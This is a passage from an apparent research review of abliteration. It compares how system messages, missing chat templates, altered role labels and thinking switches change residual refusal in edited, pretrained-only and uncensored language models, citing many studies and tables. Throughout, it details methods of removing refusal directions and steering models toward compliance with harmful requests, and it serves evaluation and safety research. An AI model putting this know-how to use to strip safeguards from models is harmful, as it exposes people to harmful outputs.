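The right-hand column is a fair baseline because each figure is within two points of the result Siu and colleagues got with no message at any stage. Extracting the direction under the message ruined the edit for Qwen2.5 72B and badly damaged it for Qwen2.5 7B, but improved it for Llama-3.1 8B. System messages can therefore matter for Qwen, even though the message had little effect in the earlier experiment, which used older Qwen models and introduced the message at a different stage.

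When a system message makes a model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike, much of the refusal signal probably cancels out of the difference between them, leaving a direction that has more to do with harmfulness or topic. An ordinary default message wouldn't have this effect, so the 72-point loss for Qwen2.5 72B can't be used to estimate how much a typical mismatch matters.

A system message that tells a model to refuse only harmful requests should sharpen the contrast between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used such a message when they tried to restore refusal in four Dolphin 3.0 models, which are uncensored fine-tunes, by adding a safety direction to the weights. In the 3-billion-parameter version based on Qwen2.5, activations on the two kinds of prompt overlapped heavily without the message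 and separated with it.

They then tested the models without the message. In that model, a direction extracted with the message raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 50.0% to 86.0%, and one extracted without it lowered the share to 33.6%. Two of the other models showed the same pattern. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.1, where both directions raised the share.

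These fine-tunes can evidently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and a system message can strengthen the distinction. Abu Shairah and colleagues show that a signal returns inside the model, but they don't report how often the Dolphin models refuse when the message is present and the weights are unchanged. Their results also don't carry over directly to abliterated models, where any returning signal would have to use a direction that the edit had not removed.

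### Newer edited models

Llama 2, released in 2023, and the first generation of Qwen are old model families. More recent studies have tested newer edited models, but those discussed here each measured compliance or refusal after removal under a single system-message condition, and that condition differed between studies.

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) compared removing one direction with removing several, up to seven. They used each model's default system message and the same 159 HarmBench requests as Arditi and colleagues.

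| Edited model, default message | ASR, one direction removed | ASR, several directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 38.9% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.0% | 96.0% |

With several directions removed, Llama-2 7B complied with 94 of the 159 requests despite its default system message. The message's effect may therefore depend on the edit as well as on the model. Removing one direction may leave other routes to refusal open, and Llama-2's message may trigger refusal through them. Without runs that omit the message, it is equally possible that removing several directions reduces refusal more under every format.

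The 0.0% for a single direction conflicts with the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues reported for the same model, requests and default message. Piras and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce the earlier figure with their setup. They extracted the direction from a different and much larger set of prompts, which may be the reason. Their single-direction edit was also weak on Llama-3 8B, so Llama-2's system message may have little to do with the 0.0% result.

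Whatever the cause, a gap of 23 points arose without any change to the system message. It would therefore be risky to compare a result with a system message from one paper to a result without one from another and attribute the difference to the message. Even within a single setup, Young found that repeating the search for an edit with a different random seed changed residual refusal substantially. Two separately made edits of the same model could differ by about 26 points through chance and sampling in the search alone. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the same edited weights with and without a system message.

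In other recent work, Siu and colleagues omitted the system message from all their tests, and *Centered Ablation* (2026) used each model's own chat template without one. However, some templates insert a default system message when the user supplies none, so the only way to be sure it was absent is to inspect the rendered prompt.

Young gave the newest models only the neutral system message that Qwen uses by default. Residual refusal varied with the removal method, ranging from 0.6% to 90.1% for Gemma 4 31B alone. A safety message could raise the lower figures considerably if these models respond to system messages as Llama-2 does, but would hardly change them if they respond as the first Qwen models did. There is no good basis for choosing between these predictions, since even Llama-2's response to a neutral message is unknown.

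Uncensored fine-tunes might refuse more often without the system message. In *Failed to uncensor?*, BlueNipples mentioned other users' reports of refusals, and a member of the organization that made the model replied that it should not refuse if people used the Dolphin system message. The reply to Byerose about another model also advised including the system tokens. These are makers' impressions, without refusal rates for prompts with and without the message, but they suggest that omitting it doesn't always make a modified model comply most.

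A better test would run the original and edited weights on the same requests under several system messages. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of how original models respond to biological research prompts, used a design that would suit this test. Its main test used one neutral system prompt. A smaller test ran five models on 36 of the prompts under four alternatives, with five attempts at each combination. One alternative omitted the system field instead of sending an empty string, and another told the model to refuse when in doubt. Testing an abliterated model and its original this way would fill the gap in the Llama-2 results and separate the effect of having any system message from the effect of a safety instruction. Many newer models could be tested, including GPT-OSS-20B, whose refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 7.0% or less after ablation in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

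## Raw completion and altered role labels

Omitting the system message leaves the rest of the chat template in place. Dropping the whole template also removes the markers that label the request as a user's turn and signal that an assistant's reply comes next, so the model may continue the request instead of answering it.

Raw completion covers several different kinds of prompt. The simplest is the request alone. Another is a plain-text script with "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" after it, which omits the template's special tokens but still indicates who speaks next. A prompt can also end at a point where only an answer makes sense. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), a study of how models choose software tools, used a few worked examples followed by a new query and the word "tool:". It calls raw completion "off-label use" for the models it tested because their documentation described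 only chat use. The same models produced far fewer unreadable outputs under their chat templates.

### A third outcome: "did not answer"

With no template, a model may neither decline a request nor attempt it. It may repeat or extend the request, go off topic, write gibberish, or run out of space before it gets to an answer. These responses belong in a third category, "did not answer", separate from refusal and compliance. In the earlier example of 100 requests to an edited model, this category would include the 15 gibberish responses and the five off-topic ones.

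In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) used a narrower version of this category when they abliterated GLM-5.3-Flash, a 320-billion-parameter model. Their judge could label a response as a refusal, as compliance or as unfinished, meaning that it hit the length limit. On 100 harmless requests, the original model refused five and hit the limit on 21. Counting everything except compliance as refusal would have given a false-refusal rate of 26% instead of 5%, even though the format was unchanged. A missing template gives a model more ways to fail to answer, so the potential error is larger.

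Some responses, such as claims not to understand the request, are hard to classify. A careful evaluator would count these as refusals but report them separately, because they may have nothing to do with safety.

### Refusal in pretrained-only models

Pretrained-only models have had no chat training, so any refusal they show cannot come from it. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested the common assumption, quoted from Arditi and colleagues, that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. They gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to three pretrained-only models and to a chat version of each. The prompt format varied because some of the pretrained-only models could not handle a chat template.

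| Pretrained-only model | Chat version | Format used for the pretrained-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat | The chat version's template, unchanged |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 9B IT | The chat version's template, with the label "model" changed to "assistant" and a colon after each label |
| LLaMA 1 7B | Vicuna 7B v1.1 | The plain labels "USER:" and "ASSISTANT:", without Vicuna's system message |

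On average, the pretrained-only models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained-only models were not refusing at random. Kissane and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and they expected this to miss some refusals, especially from the pretrained-only models. They warn against relying on the exact rates, because small changes to a prompt can greatly alter what these models write.

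Under the official template, the pretrained-only Gemma model mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense. Changing one label and adding two colons made it usable. Kissane and colleagues don't report a refusal rate for the official template, so the new labels' effect on refusal itself is unknown. But a tester who used only the official template would probably have recorded very few refusals and could have wrongly concluded that the model had no tendency to refuse.

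Part of the gap between 48% and 90% may come from the different formats rather than from chat training. Qwen's two versions could share a template, but the pretrained-only Gemma and LLaMA models used a different format from their chat versions.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found a similar refusal rate in a much newer model. They gave the pretrained-only version of Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe and 250 safe requests, using the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:", and sampled eight responses to each. The model refused 56.3% of the time on unsafe requests and 5.5% on safe ones. A model continuing a script may also write the user's next line, so the researchers stopped each response at the next "User:".

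They used WildGuard to classify refusal and harmfulness separately. It classified 56.3% of the responses to unsafe requests as refusals and 27.3% as harmful, which leaves about 16% that were neither. That is only a rough estimate of how often the model did not answer, because some of these responses may be harmless but genuine attempts at an answer, while some in the harmful category only repeated the request. Counting every response that wasn't a refusal as compliance would give a compliance rate of 43.7%, which is clearly too high.

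### Where pretrained refusal comes from

Readers of *Base LLMs Refuse Too* questioned whether Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were pretrained-only models in the traditional sense. One pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, the next generation, had included instruction-following data and text written by Qwen 1.5 models in its pretraining. This reader suspected that the same was true of Qwen 1.5, which would explain why a supposedly pretrained-only model worked well with a chat template. Google had also filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove unsafe text. If a model rarely sees a harmful request followed by a harmful answer, a refusal may become a more likely continuation.

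This does not easily explain LLaMA 1, which refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Because of LLaMA 1, the reader who had suggested filtering as the main cause withdrew the suggestion, but still thought that filtering and ChatGPT text might explain why newer models refuse more fluently.

Another reader proposed testing Pythia, a model with publicly known training data. One of the post's authors replied that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:", and 100% when Vicuna's system message was added. That message describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention safety or refusal. Many of the refusals were claims not to understand or to be incapable, and Pythia often wrote nonsense when it had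 only the plain labels. This was an informal check of one weak model, but the 87-point difference is too large to ignore. Describing the speakers can evidently produce refusals without any instruction to refuse.

One commenter found this unsurprising. Assistants in ordinary text sometimes decline improper instructions, so a model predicting an assistant's next words should sometimes refuse too. The same model would presumably refuse less often when predicting the words of a "henchman". Nobody in the discussion tested this, but it implies that a role label affects refusal through its meaning as well as its familiarity from chat training. Replacing "assistant" with another word could then change refusal even in a model that had never been trained on a chat template.

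For Olmo, there is direct evidence that the training data contains refusals. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from its pretraining sources and mid-training, a later stage that uses more selected data. Each had a paragraph starting with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". Some may not be refusals of harmful requests, but the model still had many chances to learn the wording before any chat training.

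### Does removal reach pretrained refusal?

Abliteration may or may not also remove refusal that a chat model learned in pretraining. The most relevant evidence comes from Kissane and colleagues, who removed refusal directions from pretrained-only models. They computed each direction from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and projected it out at every layer and token position.

Ablating refusal directions taken from the chat versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 almost ended refusal in the pretrained-only versions, so these models seem to use much the same refusal mechanism before and after chat training. The Gemma result is also some evidence that the directions transfer across formats, because the pretrained-only model was run with altered role labels.

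LLaMA 1, a pretrained-only model, kept refusing harmful requests after the researchers projected out the refusal direction. Removal worked in Vicuna, its chat version, but only with a direction taken from Vicuna itself. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. Kissane and colleagues suggest that refusal in LLaMA 1 may not depend on a single direction. Adding a direction to its activations increased refusal, but the direction from LLaMA 1 itself often produced claims of incompetence, so removing it might have left another kind of refusal untouched. LLaMA 1 was also a weak model that sometimes just repeated the request, which could have affected the results.

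Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, removed refusal from three other pretrained-only models by a different method. They searched each model for a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, and whose removal would make the rest of the model comply. Before removal, Llama-3 8B refused 48.0% of one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 7B refused 35.2% and Mistral 7B refused 15.6%. Switching off these neurons, which made up less than 1% of each model's parameters, reduced all three rates to zero.

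On HarmBench, the same edit left refusal rates between 0% and 0.63%, but the models complied with only 88% to 91% of requests. About 8% to 12% of the responses therefore neither refused nor complied.

Yu and colleagues also found that different, partly overlapping sets of neurons can each produce refusals in the same model. Independent searches at a single stage of Llama-3 8B's safety training found sets that overlapped by only 26% on average. Switching off one set was enough to end refusal in the pretrained-only models, but this may not hold under every prompt format, because refusal under a different format could depend more on neurons outside that set.

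### Original and distilled models under five formats

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published work to a direct cross-format test. Knowledge distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The researchers distilled three small chat models on harmless data and found that this weakened their safety as a side effect. They then tested the original and distilled versions under five formats on 1,600 HarmBench test cases. None of these models had been abliterated or deliberately uncensored.

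The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the original models and for versions distilled with the official chat template. "Plain instruction labels" means a text format with the headings "Instruction" and "Response" and no special tokens.

| Model | Official template | Boundary tokens removed | Role labels removed | Plain instruction labels | Request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 12.2% | 16.4% | 22.3% | 35.4% | 35.7% |
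| Llama 3.2 3B, distilled | 39.8% | 25.8% | 24.8% | 42.6% | 39.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 11.6% | 15.7% | 17.8% | 17.8% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, distilled | 19.6% | 23.4% | 26.0% | 27.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, original | 17.7% | 32.4% | 48.8% | 33.9% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, distilled | 30.8% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 38.6% | 32.8% |

Every departure from the official template raised the ASR of all three original models, but by very different amounts. When the prompt contained only the request, the ASR almost tripled for Llama but rose by three points for Gemma. Practitioners have also found in small, informal tests that original models refuse less without their templates.

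Removing more of the template didn't always raise the rate further. The original Qwen complied most often without role labels, at 48.8%, but only 32.1% of the time when it received just the request. Given only the request, it may have refused more often, or more often failed to answer, for example by extending the request. Budathoki and colleagues report only the ASR for these tests, so we can't tell which happened.

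Removing the role labels raised the original Llama's ASR by 10 points but lowered the distilled version's by 15. Distillation therefore appears to raise the ASR by 28 points when both models are tested with the official template, but by only two points when they are tested without role labels. Because changing the weights can reverse the effect of the format, abliterated models may not respond to a missing template as the original models do.

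The only other reversal in the table is a small one in Gemma, where sending just the request raised the original model's ASR by about three points and lowered the distilled version's by about the same amount. Llama's reversal may be exaggerated, because the 39.8% looks unusually high. Distilling the same model with two other training objectives gave an ASR of only about 26% under the official template, which is still slightly above the 24.8% measured without role labels.

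Budathoki and colleagues removed a refusal direction from the distilled models in a small additional experiment with 40 harmful requests. The ASR rose from 25.0% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20.0% to 55.0% in Qwen, but fell from 35.0% to 20.0% in Llama. Llama's repetitive or off-topic responses rose from one to nine, and the judge counted these as non-compliant. Its ASR fell by six responses, so the eight additional failures to answer are more than enough to explain the drop without any gain in safety. The researchers don't report repeating this experiment under other formats.

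### Abliteration after safety pretraining

Some developers teach refusal during pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. They replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or with roles such as "student" and "teacher". Because these dialogues contain refusals from many kinds of speakers, a trained model's refusal may depend less on the usual assistant label.

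In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri and colleagues tested whether this kind of refusal survives abliteration. They used six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their pretraining data, and four other open models (SmolLM2, Qwen3, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4). They tested each model with and without abliteration, for a total of 20 systems. Each system received 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, and ChatGPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

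After abliteration, the versions of the small model with the simplest safety data refused much less often. One was trained only on web text that a classifier rated safe. Another was also trained on unsafe text rewritten as educational material. It refused the most harmful prompts before abliteration but complied with many of them afterward. Adding refusal dialogues to this data made refusal more robust, as did adding tags that marked text as harmful or safe. The version trained with all of these changed least and still refused most harmful prompts after abliteration. Among the other models, abliteration reduced refusal most in Llama 3.3 and not at all in Qwen3.

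Agnihotri and colleagues tested each system on only 50 harmful prompts and give no error bars. Each refusal rate has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so small differences between versions are unreliable. The large drops in some versions and the near absence of change in others are more convincing.

Agnihotri and colleagues write that they centered the activations within each class of prompts, harmful and harmless, before looking for the direction of greatest variation. Taken literally, this step subtracts each class's average and so removes the difference between the averages, which the classic method uses. The resulting direction would describe variation within each class and might have little to do with refusal. Their edit clearly reduced refusal in several models, so the description may be inaccurate. But a poorly chosen direction could also explain why some models, including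 Qwen3, seemed robust.

Agnihotri and colleagues don't state which prompt format they used, so their study also can't show what happens without a chat template. They probably used a chat format, because the names of the model files suggest that all of the models had already received instruction training. Their judge had to choose between refusal and non-refusal, with no category for failing to answer. The results suggest that refusal taught in pretraining can survive an edit, but they don't show whether it can survive an edit and a change of format together.

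*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a method that adds regular reflections on safety to the pretraining data, and reports tests of the resulting models on completion prompts before any fine-tuning. The ASR was 9.89% without the method, and 2.92% and 1.01% with two versions of it. This is some evidence that safety learned in pretraining can affect behavior before any chat training. However, even the model without the method produced harmful output only about a tenth of the time, and its other responses were not necessarily refusals. A low ASR in a completion test is therefore weak evidence that a model refuses.

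### Two predictions for edited models

No published study appears to have tested the same abliterated weights with an official template, as raw completion, and with altered role labels. The available evidence supports opposite predictions about the results of such a study.

The first is that residual refusal would fall without the assistant cue. Original models refuse less when the post-instruction tokens are missing, and they comply more often when the rest of the template is also removed. Pythia refused far more often when its prompt included a description of an AI assistant. If the refusals that remain after abliteration also depend on the model taking the assistant's role, removing that role should eliminate some of them.

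The second prediction is that refusal learned in pretraining would survive the edit and show up in raw text. The edit targets a direction measured under the chat template, but a different mechanism may produce refusals in text that looks more like pretraining data. LLaMA 1 is the best candidate because removing a direction worked in its chat version, Vicuna, but not in the pretrained-only model. An abliterated Vicuna might therefore refuse more often with plain labels than with its usual system message. Models whose pretraining data included refusals from many kinds of speakers might also keep refusing under unfamiliar labels.

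The first prediction is more plausible for models like Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. In these models, the direction from the chat version also removed refusal from the pretrained-only version, so little pretrained refusal should be left to reappear. The second prediction is more plausible for models with refusal spread throughout their pretraining data. Developers often don't publish that data, so it is hard to know in advance which prediction fits a new model.

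A test of these predictions would need to count refusals, compliance and failures to answer separately. It should also change one part of the format at a time. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of whether models point out errors, has a suitable design because it changes only the role label and keeps the content byte-identical. It would also help to run harmless requests under every format. If an edited model fails to answer 30% of harmless requests under some format, a similar failure rate on harmful ones is probably due to the format rather than safety training.

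## Thinking switches in the template

Both settings of a thinking switch are formats the developer intended, unlike a prompt with the template removed or its role labels changed. The same weights can therefore receive the same request in two official formats, one that lets the model write out its reasoning first and one that has it answer directly. With reasoning on, a refusal can develop in the reasoning text, which the model generates after the prompt ends, so a refusal rate measured under one setting may not hold under the other.

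### How the switch changes the prompt

A reasoning model writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives its answer. A template can open the reasoning section by ending the prompt with the first marker, close it in advance by adding both markers with nothing between them, or leave both markers out.

Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 describes a "hard switch", a template setting that turns reasoning off. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us*, the template then adds an empty reasoning passage after the assistant label, so the model's next token starts the answer. Templates for earlier reasoning models put the marker that opens the reasoning passage into every prompt. Qwen3 also has a soft switch, an instruction in the user's message that leaves the template unchanged.

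In Google's Gemma 4, by contrast, turning reasoning on adds a system turn that contains a special thinking token, according to *gemma4 reasoning parser*, a documentation page for vLLM, a program that runs models. Google's *Thinking mode in Gemma* shows that when reasoning is off, the prompt depends on the model's size.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | the usual prompt, then an empty reasoning passage | the usual prompt |
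| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B (the smallest) | the usual prompt | a system turn with a thinking token, then the usual prompt |
| Gemma 4 12B, 26B and 31B | the usual prompt, then an empty reasoning passage | a system turn with a thinking token, then the usual prompt |

Google added the empty passage for the larger models because they sometimes wrote reasoning even with the switch off. The switch therefore changes the prompt in two places in these models, so a difference in refusal between the settings could come from the reasoning or from the new system turn. To separate the two, a tester would need a prompt that combines parts of both settings in a way the official template does not, such as the thinking token followed by an empty passage.

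People who never touch the switch can still end up with different settings. Gemma 4 12B's template leaves thinking off by default, according to Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, an August 2026 comparison of modified versions of that model. LM Studio, an app for running models at home, turns it on. Even with thinking off, Gemma 4's template skips the empty thinking passage when the person running the model supplies the opening words of the answer, according to a contributor's proposed fix on Hugging Face. The model may then write reasoning that the setting was supposed to prevent.

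The switch also affects how researchers find a refusal direction. The classic method scores refusal by the first token after the prompt, but with thinking on, that token begins the reasoning and reveals little about the answer. In *From Latents to Wires*, a study of targeted edits to open models, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the usual template positions when thinking was off. With thinking on, each request produced its own reasoning, so those positions no longer lined up, and they measured at the token that closes the reasoning instead.

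### How refusal can form after the prompt ends

A model that can't reason before answering must start its answer directly after the prompt, so whatever leads it to refuse must already be present by the last template token. With thinking on, a model may write thousands of characters before the answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so if an early sentence describes the request as dangerous, the answer depends on that sentence as well as on the request.

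*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested this in four original models. Two were Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on text from its much larger R1 model. The others were Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. For each request, the researchers generated five reasoning passages, then five answers from each passage. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for specific, convincing compliance. If the reasoning influences the decision, answers that share a passage should agree more than answers that share only the request.

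Answers that followed the same reasoning passage agreed more with each other. In DeepSeek's Llama model, the average standard deviation of the scores was 0.212 across all answers to a request and 0.108 across answers from the same passage. In GPT-OSS, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. Grouping the answers can lower the average even if the reasoning has no effect. For example, if one answer in 25 differs completely from the rest, the standard deviation is 0.196 overall but averages only 0.08 within five groups of five, a drop of 59%. DeepSeek's drop of about half could therefore be partly an artefact of grouping, but GPT-OSS's drop of more than 90% is too large to explain this way.

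Individual requests give clearer evidence. For one request, DeepSeek's Llama model, with its weights unchanged, wrote three passages that each led to refusal in all ten answers and two that each led to full compliance in all ten. The researchers chose such cases because they varied so much, and many other requests led to refusal whatever the model wrote.

In DeepSeek's Llama model, the opening sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model refused. When researchers supplied that sentence and let the model continue, two sentences with nearly the same meaning produced average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 runs. DeepSeek's Qwen model, trained on text from the same R1 model, scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two sentences. GPT-OSS's reasoning moved more gradually towards refusal or compliance. An empty reasoning passage removes all of this text, including the opening sentence.

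Jin and colleagues offer weaker support from GLM-4.7-Flash. They asked another language model to find the earliest decisive cue in each of GLM's outputs, and 96 of the 97 cues were in the reasoning. But reasoning comes before the answer, so the earliest cue was likely to be there anyway. Only one of the four runs concerned refusal, while the other three concerned what the model claimed about itself, such as its identity.

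### Removing directions from the prompt or the reasoning

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* also projected refusal directions out of its four models. It computed one direction from the template tokens at the end of the prompt, by comparing requests that a model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered. It computed another from the reasoning, by comparing passages that led to refusal with passages that led to compliance. The paper tested the results on 487 held-out harmful or borderline requests.

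| Model | Refusal before removal | After removing the end-of-prompt direction | After removing the reasoning direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

DeepSeek's Llama model still refused a tenth of the requests with the end-of-prompt direction and almost none with the reasoning direction. The other three models provide little evidence that reasoning models need a direction taken from their reasoning. Their results with the two directions differed by 0.2 to 3.5 points, and on 24 requests that all four original models had refused, the end-of-prompt direction produced the higher average score in each of these three. The two directions generally had a low cosine similarity, so similar results didn't mean that the two were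 the same vector.

Thinking stayed on throughout. The experiment therefore shows that a direction measured before the reasoning can be used to remove much of the refusal that follows it. It didn't test making an edit with an empty reasoning passage in the prompt and then turning thinking on.

The percentages also depend on how unfinished answers are scored. The researchers gave a run 0, the same as a refusal, if it reached the length limit before the reasoning ended, to avoid exaggerating the success of the edit. They counted a request as refused if its average score was below 0.4. If a model complies fully in nine of 25 runs and never finishes the other 16, the average is 0.36 and the request counts as refused, even though the model never declined it. If the model complies fully in ten runs and refuses in 15, the average is 0.40 and the request doesn't count as refused.

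This matters most for GPT-OSS. On the 24 requests, removing the end-of-prompt direction raised the share of unfinished runs from 2.4% to 39.9%. Some of the reasoning looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The average score was 0.562 with unfinished runs counted as zero, or about 0.94 for the runs that finished. The edit had almost eliminated refusal in the finished runs, and the main remaining problem was that the model often failed to produce an answer. The 7.0% in the table may therefore include requests that GPT-OSS never refused.

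Removing the reasoning direction also affected harmless tasks. On three demanding tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, scores fell with two exceptions, typically by 5% to 30% of their original value. Loops could account for some of this loss, as they did in one of the models that Abliterlitics tested with thinking on, using GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. That model, an abliterated version of Gemma 4 12B, solved 66.9% of the problems, against 82.0% for the original, but it never finished reasoning on 24.0% of them. Among the problems that each model answered, the abliterated version scored 88.0% and the original 88.7%, so the edit lowered the overall score mainly by making the model get stuck much more often.

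### Steering with the reasoning held fixed

An edit acts on both the reasoning and the answer, so an ordinary test can't show which matters more. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the two in DeepSeek's Llama model. They used steering instead of editing the weights. While the model ran, they subtracted a multiple of a refusal direction from its activations at one layer, pushing them away from refusal. They tested 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused without steering.

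| Direction used for steering | Reasoning passage | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| From the end of the request's template tokens | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| From the end of the reasoning | Original, held fixed | 43% |
| From the end of the request's template tokens | None | 70% |
| From the end of the request's template tokens | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

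When Yang and colleagues kept the reasoning that had led the model to refuse and had it write a new answer after it, steering reversed at most 43% of the refusals. Removing that reasoning raised compliance to 70% with the same kind of steering, so the reasoning had been sustaining the refusals. When the model could rewrite its reasoning under steering, compliance reached 94%. The rewritten reasoning still produced 48% compliance after steering was turned off, so the text alone accounted for a good part of the effect.

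Yang and colleagues don't report how often the unsteered model complies without its reasoning. The 0% baseline applies only when the original passage is present. The gap between 39% and 70% still shows that the passage matters, but not how much steering achieves without one.

The percentages also come from the layer that worked best in each condition, which inflates them somewhat. With 100 requests, the standard error is about five points, so 39% and 43% are indistinguishable. Refusals were also harder than usual to score. On 50 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, a search for stock phrases recognized only 36% of the refusals, while the safety classifier they used instead recognized 84%.

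Running an abliterated model with thinking on is most like the 94% condition, because the edit is active while the model writes its reasoning. Running it with thinking off is closer to the 70% condition. The 39% condition would be relevant if someone pasted the original model's reasoning into the edited model's prompt. If abliteration behaved like steering in this model, turning thinking on would lower residual refusal.

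### Edits made under one setting

FriendliAI's *gemma 4 12B it qat q4 0 unquantized heretic*, a hosting company's copy of a model card, reports the opposite for an abliterated Gemma 4 12B. The model's maker edited and tested the first release with thinking off, then found that it still refused with thinking on. The maker retuned it with thinking on and reports that it then refused about 22% of an adversarial set of harmful requests, compared with about 99% for the original model under the same setting.

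This is the most direct evidence that an edit made under one setting of the switch can fail under the other, and it comes from a model that people downloaded. But the maker gives no refusal rate for the first release under either setting, or for the retuned version with thinking off. In Gemma 4 the switch also adds a system turn, which could have brought back some refusals even if the reasoning had no effect. The maker's explanation, that the decision forms during the reasoning, is plausible but untested.

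As a comparison for their own method, Jin and colleagues removed a refusal direction from GLM-4.7-Flash in two separate edits, one made with thinking off and one with thinking on, and tested each under the setting used to make it. Some refusal survived among ten held-out requests with thinking off and none with thinking on, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. The requests all concerned fictional adult writing, each direction came from only five refused requests, and the thinking-on runs included a system prompt asking for brief reasoning.

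Thinking therefore doesn't always make refusal harder to remove. The edit that failed with thinking on had been tuned for thinking off, while the interventions that succeeded were designed for thinking on. That difference could explain the results, but one model card and a handful of small experiments can't establish it. Young turned reasoning off for every model when comparing removal methods, so the residual refusal rates from that comparison may not hold with thinking on.

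### The original model as a control

Abliterlitics ran one of the few public tests that include both a modified model and its original with thinking explicitly turned on. The main comparison covered the original Gemma 4 12B, ten abliterated versions and two adapters, which are small sets of trained weights loaded on top of the original. Each model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a language model judged the responses. Abliterlitics then repeated the test with thinking on for only the original and the two adapters.

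The original model's ASR, scored by a keyword classifier, rose from 18.8% to 33.5%, or from 75 requests to 134. Nobody had modified its weights, so the increase came from the change of setting, the scoring or ordinary variation between runs. Variation alone probably doesn't explain it, because when Abliterlitics ran one adapter twice with thinking on, the results agreed on 96.5% of requests.

Scoring is a much more likely cause. In the thinking-on tests, the keyword classifier reported 16 to 19 points more compliance than the judge did. Abliterlitics advises judging responses by their content, not their length, which suggests that long reasoning had misled the classifier. The judge probably never scored the original model's thinking-on run. Abliterlitics lists 6,000 verdicts overall, of which 5,200 are for the main test of 13 models. The remaining 800 are enough for only two more runs of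 400 requests. If the overcount was as large for the original model, its true ASR with thinking on was between 14.5% and 17.5%. That is below the 21.0% the judge found in the main test, so the apparent rise of 14.7 points may not be real.

The main test is also not a clean thinking-off baseline. The template turns thinking off by default, but Abliterlitics recorded an average of 6,273 characters of reasoning per response from the original model in that test. This discrepancy is a good reason to follow Abliterlitics' recommendation to set the switch explicitly and inspect the rendered prompt before comparing results.

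Evaluators also have to decide whether to judge the reasoning or only the answer. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the unsteered model discussed harmful methods in its reasoning and then refused in its answer. A judge that reads only the answer would record a refusal, while one that reads both might record compliance. Abliterlitics' judge read both. In the main test, one abliterated model produced 80 empty answers, but the judge recorded only 41 refusals and counted every other response as compliance, so at least 39 empty answers must have counted as compliance because of their reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* would have scored an unfinished response as 0. Jin and colleagues cut the reasoning off at 2,048 tokens, closed the passage themselves and judged the answer that followed. The same unfinished response could therefore count as compliance, count as a refusal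 or be judged on whatever the model wrote when forced to answer.

Abliterlitics concludes that results with thinking on are meaningless without results from the original model under the same setting. Suppose an edited model complies with 50% of harmful requests with thinking off and 65% with it on. If the original model's rate rises from 19% to 34%, the edit adds 31 points under both settings, and the increase comes from the format or the scoring. If the original stays at 19%, the edit adds 31 points with thinking off and 46 with it on, which would suggest that the edit works better when the model reasons first. All four runs need the same judge and the same rule for unfinished reasoning, or the subtraction will mix differences in scoring with differences in refusal.

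## Uncensored fine-tunes and the format they were trained on

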